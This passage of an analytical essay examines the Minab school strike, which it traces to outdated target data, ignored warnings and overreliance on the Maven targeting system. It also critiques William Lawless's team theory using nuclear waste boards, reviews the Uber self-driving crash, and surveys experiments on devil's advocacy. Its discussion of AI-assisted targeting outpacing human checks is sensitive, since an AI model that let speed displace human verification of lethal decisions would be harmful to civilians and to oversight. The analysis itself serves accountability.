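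| Before the strike | Staff bypassed built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" | Leak from three sources, via The New Arab |
| Before the strike | Central Command officers drew up coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data | Preliminary finding, leaked to The New York Times |
| 28 February | US Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Preliminary finding, leaked; a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door supports it |

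Accounts differ on the details. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area and was not sure whether the US had confused the two.

The analyst's note was a very strong objection because it concerned this particular building and gave a fact that others could check. It had no effect because of how the military stores information. The official target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

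Connections alone might not have been enough, since each office could assume that another had checked. Every entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current, but the Post's sources could say only that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. Central Command's officers are also supposed to check what the agencies send them. The New York Times compares the case with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

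The warnings failed differently, because the people preparing the targets received them but ignored them. CNN's sources blame haste, but the warnings may also have been too common to seem important. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 entries are dangerously out of date, and the software flags 500 entries as old, including all 10. A flag then raises the chance that an entry is wrong from 1% to only 2%. Overriding a flag would be right 98% of the time, so people would soon learn to do it.

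That would still be a bad habit, because a flagged strike only has to be checked again, not cancelled. If each check took ten minutes, ten analysts could clear all 500 flags in a little over eight hours. The check would have been easy in Minab, where a play area next to the building was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A red team in Kabul might have had no way to find out what the aid office was, but a public website showed what the Minab building was.

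The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it for the school.

### What Maven did and did not do

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to help staff find and rank targets. The US version uses Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven reportedly proposed about 1,000 targets on the first day.

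There is no public evidence that AI proposed the school as a target. Officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault and that the mistake was more likely an ordinary human one. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the US had planned for a war with Iran for decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who also blame humans.

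Later leaks to Bloomberg suggest that AI mattered in another way. Officials involved in the unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven helped staff draw up and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it didn't do. This is compatible with the earlier account, because people could have made the original mistake and then relied on the software to catch it.

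If that is what happened, the lack of a warning from Maven was no more informative than the lack of an objection from a reviewer who never objects. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. This suggests, but does not prove, that Maven could not do this properly in February.

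CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say that staff ignored warnings built into the target-development platform, while Bloomberg's say that Maven gave no warning. They could both be right if the warnings came from a different program, or if they were general reminders about old data and Maven gave no specific warning about Minab. More warnings might help a team that trusts the system whenever it gives none, but they won't help a team that ignores them.

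Critics of Maven also cite its accuracy. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the problem was an outdated label on a building. Even perfect recognition of tanks and trucks would not have corrected that label.

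### The argument over speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, set out the military's case in March. He said that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds so that commanders can decide faster than the enemy can react, and that humans always make the final decision about what to shoot. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the pace of the campaign had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Such speed can save lives, including civilian lives, if it allows forces to destroy missiles before they are launched.

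This argument is stronger for moving targets than for a building that had stood in the same place for years, in a campaign whose start date the US and Israel chose. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and the school may have been one of them. But if its entry was as old as the former official supposed, the military had years to check it.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. The Minab strike supports their point even if AI did not choose the target, because an officer who approves a strike based on a false entry, with no time to question it, makes the final decision without checking the information behind it.

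Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data was no "blameless mistake", because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Whether the strike broke this rule depends largely on what was feasible, and the case for a violation is stronger if staff dismissed a warning than if they never saw one.

The number of strikes matters as well as the accuracy of each. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, all of them legitimate. If one target in a thousand was a mistake, that would be at least 13 mistakes. AI could make each strike more accurate and still lead to more civilian deaths if it let the military attack many more targets.

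An earlier use of Maven gives some idea of whether this happens. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis by The Intercept and Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It looks at alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026):

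| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise came from the number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The strikes also became somewhat deadlier, but a change from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance when the first period has only 64 strikes. The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where the earlier "near certainty" standard no longer applied.

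The Somalia data count against the claim that Maven made targeting visibly safer, a claim its advocates ought to be able to support. They do not show that Maven caused deaths, and Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. Outsiders can't properly test whether Maven made targeting safer because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A military spokesperson told Airwars that the military itself could not tell which strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024 had used it.

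### The cuts to civilian protection

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon founded in 2023 as part of its civilian harm plan, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) takes these figures from an unreleased Pentagon report. Bloomberg's sources described cuts of about 90% across the department. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

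The evidence shows at most that the cuts removed one chance of catching the error, not that they caused the strike. A writer for Lawfare rightly argues that the earlier programme existed to prevent just this kind of mistake. But the entry was wrong years before anyone cut the staff, and it stayed wrong in 2023 and 2024, while the programme was growing. Ten people at Central Command might have looked at the school, or they might have spent those weeks on other sites among the thousands on the list. Current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths.

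Their effect on the aftermath is clearer. The centre's job was to learn from mistakes like the Minab strike, but officials told Turse that its remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents, including this one.

### What might have stopped the strike

Of the possible remedies, connecting the databases fits the leaked facts best. The analyst's 2019 note would have appeared next to the entry it contradicted, and nobody would have had to rediscover the school in the last days before a war. Someone would also have had to be responsible for accepting the correction or explaining why not. Some targeting experts also want software to compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

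A red team would have been less likely to find this particular school, but it could have found the type of error. If a red team compared 100 randomly chosen targets from the earlier invented list of 1,000, which has 10 bad entries, with recent images, it would have only a 10% chance of checking the school but about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad entry. One would be enough to show that the planners could not trust the list. They might still have ignored the finding, as Central Command's planners largely ignored their red team in 2013.

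Giving each reviewer fewer targets would help only if they used the extra time to question old entries. Reviewers had apparently kept Minab's entry through several reviews before the war, when they were under less pressure. More time would have made the most difference to the staff who saw the warnings but continued.

For them, the better remedy is a forced stop, in which the system would not release a target with old intelligence until a named person had confirmed it against a recent image. The warning would become a veto that is easy to lift. People in a hurry might still confirm a target without looking at the image, but there would be a record of who did. The stop would also slow the campaign down, so a commander might refuse it, although a ten-minute delay matters little when the target is a building. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises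 the lack of a compulsory pause and independent audit after grave harm to civilians. That kind of stop would have come too late for Minab, but it might have exposed other bad entries before US forces struck the rest of the list.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven's early development, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. He told the Post that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge for systems like Maven. As the pace of a war increases, he said, "there have to be checks and balances in place".

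## William Lawless's theory of teams and the two nuclear waste boards

William Lawless, who works in mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Augusta, Georgia, has a general theory of why checks like those proposed after the Kabul and Minab mistakes should work. He argues that a team facing uncertainty, with or without machines, does best when its members openly debate rival interpretations and then decide by majority. He supports the theory with an equation modelled on the uncertainty principle of quantum physics and a comparison of two citizen boards that advise the US government on nuclear waste.

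A close reading shows that the equation is unsound. The comparison of the boards is weak evidence for majority voting, but it raises the practical question of whether an objector should be able to block a decision or only argue against it.

### Why Lawless distrusts data about individuals

Lawless builds on the National Academies' point that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. He attributes this to people in different roles seeing different things. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, Lawless (2022) gives the example of a small restaurant with a waiter, a cashier and a cook. He compares such teammates to people looking at a drawing that shows either two faces or a candlestick, which nobody can see both ways at once. If a researcher interviews the three separately, their answers may not correlate, and averaging them will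 not reconstruct what happened in the restaurant. In his view, standard statistics discards the interdependence that makes a group a team, because it often treats each observation as independent of the others.

This is partly true. A fast cook does not guarantee fast service if the waiter is slow. But information about the members still helps, since a restaurant with a bad cook will serve bad food however good the waiter is. Lawless goes much further, arguing that organisations can find good teams only by trial and error, and that nobody can replicate the best ones.

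In Lawless's theory, people facing uncertainty can interpret the same event in endless ways, some of them dangerous. He sees two ways to settle on one interpretation. A leader can suppress the others, or the team can debate the favoured interpretation against its rivals and let the majority choose. He counts consensus seeking as a form of suppression, because one determined member can stop everyone else from acting. His model for debate is the courtroom, where two lawyers argue opposite cases before a neutral jury, under a judge's rules. Lawless (2023), in *Autonomous Human Machine Teams*, concludes that debate is "the primary means to ground truth".

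Lawless's theory depends on neutral members who act as a jury. Lawless and Whitton (2006), in *The Reduction of Risk Perception*, argue that a few strong opponents naturally drive a group's discussion while others stay neutral. The opponents need the neutrals' votes, so they have to find arguments that will persuade people who do not already agree with them. Consensus seeking draws the neutrals into the negotiation, leaving nobody to judge it. A researcher could test this part of the theory without any physics, by counting how often neutral members change their minds during a debate and how often they move towards the right answer.

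### The equation

Lawless describes a trade-off between a team's structure and its performance:

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) = C

Here Δ means uncertainty, "structure" means the entropy the team's structure produces, "performance" means the entropy the team produces by doing its work, and C is a constant. Lawless draws on two meanings of entropy. In physics, it is roughly a measure of disorder, and an engine that wastes energy as heat produces more of it. In information theory, it measures how uncertain an observer is about the state of a system.

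The idea behind the equation is that a team has limited energy, and whatever it spends on quarrels, misunderstandings or surplus members is unavailable for its mission. A good team should therefore produce very little entropy through its structure and a lot through its work, since Lawless treats the latter as a sign that the team is putting its energy into the task. He compares this to focusing a telescope, and adds that the telescope also has to point the right way.

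His 2022 papers apply the trade-off to several kinds of team:

| Team | Entropy from its structure | Performance | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | Low | High, if it aims at the right goal | Apple, which quickly absorbs the small firms it buys |
| Dysfunctional | High | Low | AOL after it bought Time Warner |
| Coerced | Low, because leaders suppress disagreement | Low, with little innovation | China under the Great Leap Forward |
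| Infiltrated | Low, because a good spy fits in | Apparently normal until the spy acts | Afghan ministries with undercover Taliban agents |

A team that runs smoothly may be healthy, but its members may also be frightened by coercion, or a deceiver may have infiltrated it, and an outsider can't tell which from how smoothly it runs. Lawless concludes that uncovering deception requires somebody to challenge an operation that appears to be running well, which is a good argument for a red team.

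Low entropy also doesn't show that a team is good. Suppose two guards have to cover two doors. If each picks a door at random, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about each guard, which one yes-or-no question would resolve, and two bits about the pair. If the second guard always takes the door the first leaves free, the pair has only one bit, because knowing where one guard is tells the observer where the other is. But the pair also has one bit if the second guard always follows the first to the same door and leaves the other unguarded. The measure is the same for coordination and copying, so a strike cell whose members all share one mistaken belief would score as well as one whose members are all right.

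Lawless's description of failing teams has a mathematical problem. He writes that when teammates quarrel or act independently, the entropy of the whole is at least as great as the sum of the entropies of its parts. In information theory, the entropy of the whole can never exceed that sum, and the two are equal when the parts are independent. He could mean physical entropy instead, but then someone would have to work out how to measure it in a quarrelling team.

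The main equation has a worse problem. It relates two uncertainties, so halving the uncertainty about a team's structure should double the uncertainty about its performance. Lawless reads this as an increase in performance itself, but a team whose results have become twice as hard to predict has not necessarily improved.

His coerced teams do not fit the equation either. If structural entropy and performance both fall, their product falls too, so it can't be constant. Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, replaces the equals sign with "greater than or equal to", but the product still can't fall below C. He could argue that coercion only hides a team's disorder, since he says it makes followers more uncertain, but then coerced teams would not have the low structural entropy that he assigns to them.

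Lawless, Whitton and colleagues (2008), in *Stakeholder decision-making for radioactive waste management advice*, borrow an established uncertainty relation of this form from signal analysis, in which the spread of a signal in time multiplied by the spread of its frequencies cannot fall below ½. A very short sound, for example, cannot have a precise pitch. Mathematicians know this constant because they calculate the frequencies from the same signal whose duration they measure. Lawless gives no comparable formula connecting a team's structure to its performance, so the value of C is undetermined.

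### What Lawless has measured

The journal that published *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* also published its reviews. One reviewer asked Lawless to define the constant, and the final paper calls it "unknown presently". The same reviewer had expected the paper to be mostly about the equation, found that only a small part was, and doubted that the section on structure and performance added much. The other reviewer mainly wanted tables and clearer prose. Neither asked how anyone could measure the two entropies. Lawless kept the disputed section and added a table of predictions and findings.

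A year later Lawless, Sofge and colleagues, in *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance*, conceded that the trade-off "may be a mathematical cul-de-sac", but said they had extended it to many subjects, including deception, emotion and company mergers. These extensions are weak support for the trade-off if Lawless infers the entropy from the outcome, as he seems to do with mergers. He says that AOL could not minimise the entropy of its new structure after it bought Time Warner in 2001, but his evidence is that the merged company did badly. On that reasoning any merger would confirm the equation, whether it failed or succeeded.

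When Lawless reviewed his evidence in 2024, he relied on proxies for entropy. He had counted surplus employees at the world's largest oil producers, relative to competitors doing the same work, and had done the same for the largest armies. The surpluses were larger in less free countries. He had also used United Nations data on the Middle East and North Africa, where countries with better-educated populations were freer, more innovative and less corrupt. These patterns could have many explanations unrelated to entropy.

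Lawless has come closest to measuring a decision-making group in his work on the nuclear waste boards. He and his colleagues proposed four quantities for a board: the uncertainty in its plans, in how it carries them out, in its resources and in the time it takes. They had data for two of these. Neither those data nor the evidence in the 2024 review includes a measured entropy for a team's structure or performance. A proper test would require choosing a measure in advance, such as the entropy of who talks to whom during a task, and checking whether it predicts the results of new teams.

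Lawless also judges rival methods on very little evidence. He dismisses "superforecasters", a group of unusually accurate forecasters trained by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, because they failed to predict Brexit and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so two misses are almost no evidence about it.

### Two boards, two ways of deciding

The nuclear waste boards are the main evidence for majority rule. The Department of Energy's two largest cleanup budgets are for Hanford, in Washington state, and Savannah River, in South Carolina. Until the mid-1980s the department regulated itself, and it mishandled its waste while assuring the public that the waste was safe. Lawless was among those who wrote about the mismanagement at the time. When the extent of the contamination became public, trust in the department collapsed, and the department set up boards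 of local citizens to advise it.

Under department policy, the boards were to work towards consensus, but each could choose its own decision rule. By 2006, four of the nine boards, including Hanford's, sought consensus, and the other five, including Savannah River's, decided by majority. All the boards are only advisory (Department of Energy, 2013). At Hanford, however, three government agencies have to respond to any advice the board adopts by consensus, according to Oregon's public broadcaster (OPB, 2026).

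The department paid for *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (Bradbury, Branch and Malone, 2003), which covered seven sites. By Lawless's account, the evaluation relied on interviews and favoured consensus. People at Hanford described a growing sense of shared interests, while critics at Savannah River said their board was captive to the department. In *DOE's Policy of Consensus Seeking Versus Truth Seeking in Traditional American Democracy*, Lawless (2004) objected that relying on interviews was like evaluating a bank without auditing its accounts. The objection was fair, and he looked for results in the field.

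He compared how much waste each site had dealt with by about 2003. Transuranic waste contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium, and goes to an underground repository in New Mexico. High-level waste, which is much more radioactive, sits in large tanks until the site seals it in glass. Lawless and Whitton later added a count of the boards' recommendations on high-level waste:

| Measure | Savannah River (majority) | Hanford (consensus) |
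|---|---|---|
| Drums of transuranic waste shipped | 2,500, rapidly increasing | 551, generally decreasing |
| High-level waste tanks closed | 2 | 0 |
| Canisters of high-level waste sealed in glass | 1,200 | 0, with a start planned by 2010 |
| Board recommendations on high-level waste, 1994 to 2005 | 29 | 14 |

The boards also wrote different kinds of advice. In 2002 Hanford's board expressed "grave concern" about shipments of transuranic waste arriving from other sites. Savannah River's board had faced a similar shipment in 2000 and recommended accepting it, provided that the department got approval to send away more waste than it brought in, preferably twice as much. Lawless sees Hanford's response as a risk perception and Savannah River's as the kind of practical bargain that majority rule encourages.

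In 2003 the department asked all nine boards to support 13 recommendations by its scientists for speeding up transuranic shipments. Four of the five majority boards agreed and three of the four consensus boards refused, and the majority boards took about a quarter as long as the consensus boards. This pattern fits the theory, but nine boards are very few. If the remaining consensus board agreed, five boards agreed in all, and there would be a one in six chance that at least four of them were majority boards even if the decision rule had no effect. A pilot experiment also fits the theory, as majority groups made more decisions in 30 minutes and an outsider judged more of them practical.

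The best example of how a board can help began in March 2000, when the department told the Savannah River board that it had shut down an incinerator whose opening the board had supported. The board cited an official report that favoured burning more waste, and asked the department to reverse the decision until it had another way to treat the waste. It also formed a group to look for a solution with the department and the state regulator. The department finished treating the watery part of the old solvent in 2004, ahead of a 2019 deadline. The oily part was still waiting when Lawless and colleagues wrote in 2008, because a contractor had found a chemical in it that needed further treatment.

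The opposition was useful because the board objected to something specific and kept asking for an alternative. The voting rule had little to do with this, since a board that had reached consensus on the same request could have done the same work.

### What else differed between the sites

Most of these measures record speed, and the 2003 comparison records agreement with the department's scientists. None records whether a board judged a risk correctly. Agreement is an odd test for these boards, because the department created them after its own assurances had proved false. A board that always agreed would have scored perfectly while providing no check. Speed is better evidence, since waste in an ageing tank is dangerous, but closing a tank quickly is an improvement only if the closure is safe.

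The sites were also very different. Hanford had 177 high-level waste tanks, which had leaked significantly more than Savannah River's. It also had about 75,800 cubic metres of transuranic waste buried before 1970, about 17 times as much as Savannah River. The comparison of drums does not account for how many each site had ready to ship. Savannah River had finished both of its tank closures by 1997, only a few years after the boards began work, so much of its lead may have come from engineering already under way.

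The politics of the two sites also differed. In 2003 a federal judge effectively halted tank closures across the country. By Lawless's account, the Savannah River board pushed the department to seek a change in the law, and a South Carolina senator supplied the amendment. The law excluded Hanford, whose board had taken no position. Lawless suggests this may be why, but the two states also had different regulators, senators and voters. In 2004 Washington's voters passed an initiative demanding that the department clean up leaking waste before it brought in more.

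Each board chose its own voting rule rather than having one assigned at random. A board whose members deeply distrusted one another might insist on consensus because nobody was willing to be outvoted, and the distrust could then slow the cleanup whatever the rule. The boards also differed in membership, as Savannah River's members sat as individuals, whereas many at Hanford represented organisations such as tribal nations, unions and cities.

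OPB's *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* (2026) reports that the department planned to cut Hanford's board on 1 October 2026 from about 70 people, including alternates, to about 20 selected by federal officials. Members will speak only for themselves. If Hanford's cleanup then speeds up, Lawless's supporters should not credit better debate, because the department will have made its critics less independent by choosing them.

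Lawless and Whitton report that the Savannah River board reached consensus about as often as Hanford's did, which is especially awkward for Lawless's theory about voting rules. They reply that the problem is seeking consensus, not reaching it. That could be true, since the possibility of a vote may change how people argue even when no vote is needed. But the finding means that the rule itself seldom decided the outcome. The Hanford Advisory Board's *Charter and Operating Ground Rules* (1997) also provided for cases in which the board could not agree, so the two rules differed less than they appear to.

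Lawless is also too quick to label Hanford's worries as perceptions and Savannah River's positions as determinations. A board next to leaking tanks has physical reasons to worry. The Savannah River board rejected advice from the National Academy of Sciences to postpone closing old tanks until better technology was available. The board may have been right, but it was not deferring to outside science. Lawless makes a similar mistake when he counts the later growth of Las Vegas against the psychologist Paul Slovic, who had predicted that a nuclear waste repository at nearby Yucca Mountain would harm the city's tourism. The repository never opened, so the growth did not test the prediction.

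Lawless acknowledged some of this in 2004, when he wrote that future comparisons should control for differences between the sites and disclosed that he was a founding member of the Savannah River board. In 2006 he and Whitton wrote that gridlock at Hanford was "not a direct result" of consensus seeking, though they said the board's focus on perceptions had made it worse. By 2022 he had dropped these cautions, writing in *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* that majority decisions had proved superior. In *Citizen Contributions to the Closure of High-Level Waste (HLW) Tanks*, Lawless (2013) likewise credits citizens with speeding up the closures.

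A Harvard Belfer Center study of the boards gives Lawless some support by questioning whether consensus suits highly contentious problems. Sager and Zakaras (2014), however, view the Hanford board favourably in *The Hanford Advisory Board* and see promising innovations in it. Lawless's field data are too weak to show that majority rule made the cleanup faster, let alone that it improved anyone's judgement of risk.

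### A vote and a veto

Lawless complains that consensus produces groupthink and also that it lets a minority block action. Groupthink should lead to quick, confident mistakes, as in Kabul, but minority vetoes should have the opposite effect and cause delay. The evidence from Hanford is nearly all about delay. In 1998 the site's manager complained that discussions of the tanks had become "increasingly contentious", which does not suggest that people were hiding their doubts.

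In a 2005 dispute, the state of Oregon vetoed a joint letter drafted by the chairs of the two boards by blocking consensus at Hanford. The letter offered "some support" for opening Yucca Mountain and asked for a national policy on buried waste. At Savannah River it barely passed, over the objections of a minority that thought the letter's support for Yucca Mountain too weak and did not want the national policy. The minority filed its own report, which Lawless drafted. The department later kept its existing policy on buried waste, as the minority had wanted.

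In this case Lawless thought the majority on his own board was wrong, and his right to record a dissent helped him. That right is closer to a red team than the voting rule is, because a red team has to put its case to the decision-maker but does not have to win a vote. A minority report puts that case under either voting rule.

For a decision to use force, majority voting may even be the wrong rule. Suppose that five people review a strike, that each independently has a 30% chance of objecting if the target is civilian, and that each has a 10% chance of objecting if it is hostile. These figures are made up, but they show how much the rule matters:

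| | One objection blocks the strike | Three objections block the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian target | 83% blocked | 16% blocked |
| Hostile target | 41% blocked | 1% blocked |

A veto would prevent most of the mistaken strikes, but it would also stop two in five of the sound ones. Majority rule would allow nearly all of the sound strikes and five in six of the mistaken ones. The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how easily the team can reconsider. A rule that speeds up a cleanup after years of delay could therefore be a poor choice for an irreversible decision. Neither rule will help much if all five reviewers share the same mistaken belief.

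Lawless noticed part of this problem. At the end of *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception*, he recalls James Madison's worry about majorities that exploit minorities and calls it an "unexpected criticism" of his view. He suggests that a red team could test whether a majority has reached its conclusion through careful analysis or emotion. This is better than majority rule alone, and it does not depend on the equation.

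### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving car. Lawless treats the crash as the failure of a two-member team made up of the car and the operator who was supposed to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings. Lawless summarises its findings:

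| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The radar detected the woman |
| 5.2 seconds before | The laser sensor detected her, and the system classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 seconds before | The system changed this to a stationary vehicle and predicted that the car would miss it |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before | It switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
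| 2.6 seconds before | It chose "bicycle", still stationary and still a miss |
| 1.5 seconds before | It went back to "unknown", and still predicted a miss |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognised a bicycle and an unavoidable hazard, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 seconds before | It sounded an alarm |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator took control |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

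Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not predict the paths of pedestrians outside crosswalks. The discarded evidence would have been strong if the system had combined it. The strike cell in Kabul made almost the opposite mistake, adding up weak signs until it felt certain.

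Uber's engineers had included the one-second pause so that the car would not brake for false alarms. At 40 miles an hour, slightly below the system's limit, a car travels about 18 metres a second and needs roughly 24 metres to stop once the brakes are on. It would have had about 46 metres left when the system first classified the obstacle as a bicycle, enough to stop, but only about 21 when the system recognised the hazard. Braking immediately could still have slowed the collision, but after the pause almost no distance was left.

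The operator was looking at her phone. The car's display had not required her to do anything for almost 20 minutes, which Lawless thinks probably encouraged her complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so there was no second person who might have looked at the road. It had also disconnected the Volvo's own safety systems, partly because their radar used the same frequency as Uber's. The NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessments, its supervision of operators and its safety culture.

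Lawless concludes that the cause was a lack of interdependence. The car and the operator worked side by side but never became a team, and neither monitored the other. He thinks the car should have detected that its operator had become complacent and stopped safely. In 2024 he extended this argument to cases where a machine could protect people from a human partner, such as the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015.

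Lawless's most useful addition is his sensible proposal that a machine should monitor its operator. The proposal does not depend on his theory, since the NTSB had already faulted Uber for failing to check whether its operators were paying attention. It is also limited, because a car that had misclassified a pedestrian for more than four seconds could not be relied on to judge its operator's decisions, although it could still have detected that she was looking down.

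The word "interdependence" explains less than it seems to, because one could equally say that the operator depended on the car too much and so felt free to look at her phone. Lawless would answer that in real interdependence each depends on the other. But he doesn't calculate either of his entropies for the car and its operator, and he doesn't use his equation to identify what went wrong.

The crash even counts against one of his recommendations, that a team should have the fewest members who can do the job because redundant ones waste its energy. Uber had removed a second operator and a second braking system, either of which might have saved the woman's life. Lawless could reply that neither was redundant, since each had something to contribute. But Uber presumably thought it could do without them, and the theory offers no way to tell a wasteful duplicate from a necessary backup before an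 accident.

The car and its operator also could not have held a debate in 5.6 seconds. The time for one was months earlier, when Uber was deciding on the pause, the crew and the Volvo's brakes. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if the operator was looking away when the pause began. Lawless similarly writes that looking for such weaknesses was Uber's job, and that the NTSB ended up doing it after the crash.

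## Laboratory experiments on devil's advocates and real dissenters

A reviewer who questioned Uber's one-second pause before the crash might have been worried about it, or might have objected only because that was her job. Researchers can test experimentally whether this difference matters by giving many groups the same problem and varying how the groups argue about it, which isn't possible with single cases such as Kabul and Minab.

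Many experiments with assigned objectors have used business problems with no known right answer, so researchers had to measure success in other ways, such as by judges' ratings. The best experiment with a known answer tested real disagreement instead. There is good evidence that assigned opposition leads to plans that score better on such measures, and some evidence that real disagreement helps groups find the right answer, but much less evidence on whether assigned objectors also help groups find it.

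### Three ways to run a meeting

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published an experiment that later researchers copied. Groups analysed a business case and recommended a strategy, using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. An invented case, a tractor company considering building a second factory, makes the procedures easier to follow.

In a dialectical inquiry session, the group splits in two. One half writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it, for example that demand for tractors will keep rising. The other half starts from opposite assumptions, such as falling demand, and writes a complete counter-plan, perhaps to repair old tractors instead of making more new ones. The two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, and write a joint recommendation based on those.

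A devil's advocacy session also begins with half the group writing a plan. The other half criticises the plan and its assumptions but doesn't have to propose an alternative. The planners revise the plan and the critics challenge it again until both halves can accept it. In a consensus session, all the members discuss the case together until they reach a recommendation that everyone can support.

Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations than consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. The follow-up, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), is more relevant to real organisations because its participants were fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning. Both forms of opposition again led to significantly better decisions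 than consensus, with no difference between the two. Managers in these groups reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision.

Lower acceptance is a problem if the same people then have to carry out the plan. The problem may lessen with practice, since the managers reacted more favourably, made better decisions and needed less time as they gained experience with the procedures.

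In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) suggest that opposition improves decisions by making fuller use of what each member can do. Groups using either form of opposition produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members' average, while consensus groups did not. But the average is a low standard. If four members working alone would write plans worth 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10, a group plan worth 7 would beat their average of 6, but the group would have done better to adopt the plan worth 9.

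### What the judges could not know

Chanin and Simko (1991) point out in *The Boundaries Extended* that judges rated the plans and assumptions in the 1986 experiment. The judges could say whether a plan was well argued, but not whether it would have worked. A plan that has been through a debate probably answers more of the objections a judge will think of, which could raise its score even if the company would still have failed. This is a serious gap for risk judgements, since the Kabul strike cell could have written a well-argued case that Ahmadi was a bomber.

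Chanin and Simko tried to avoid the problem with a computer game in which each group ran a company. Sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers played it, divided equally among dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus and a control condition. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent significantly more on factories and research than the other groups, which Chanin and Simko count as better long-term planning.

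Chanin and Simko report only what the groups spent, although the game could have shown which companies did best. Spending is objective, but it does not measure how good the decisions were, because a company can build too many factories. Chanin and Simko complain that researchers have rarely tested whether these methods lead to plans that succeed.

Their participants were more satisfied with both forms of opposition than with consensus, the reverse of the 1986 finding, and some found dialectical inquiry "exhilarating". So opposition need not make a meeting unpleasant. The difference between the studies may come from the task, since people who play a game over several rounds see the results of their arguments, whereas people who work on a written case finish when they hand in the plan.

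### Is a counter-plan better than a critique?

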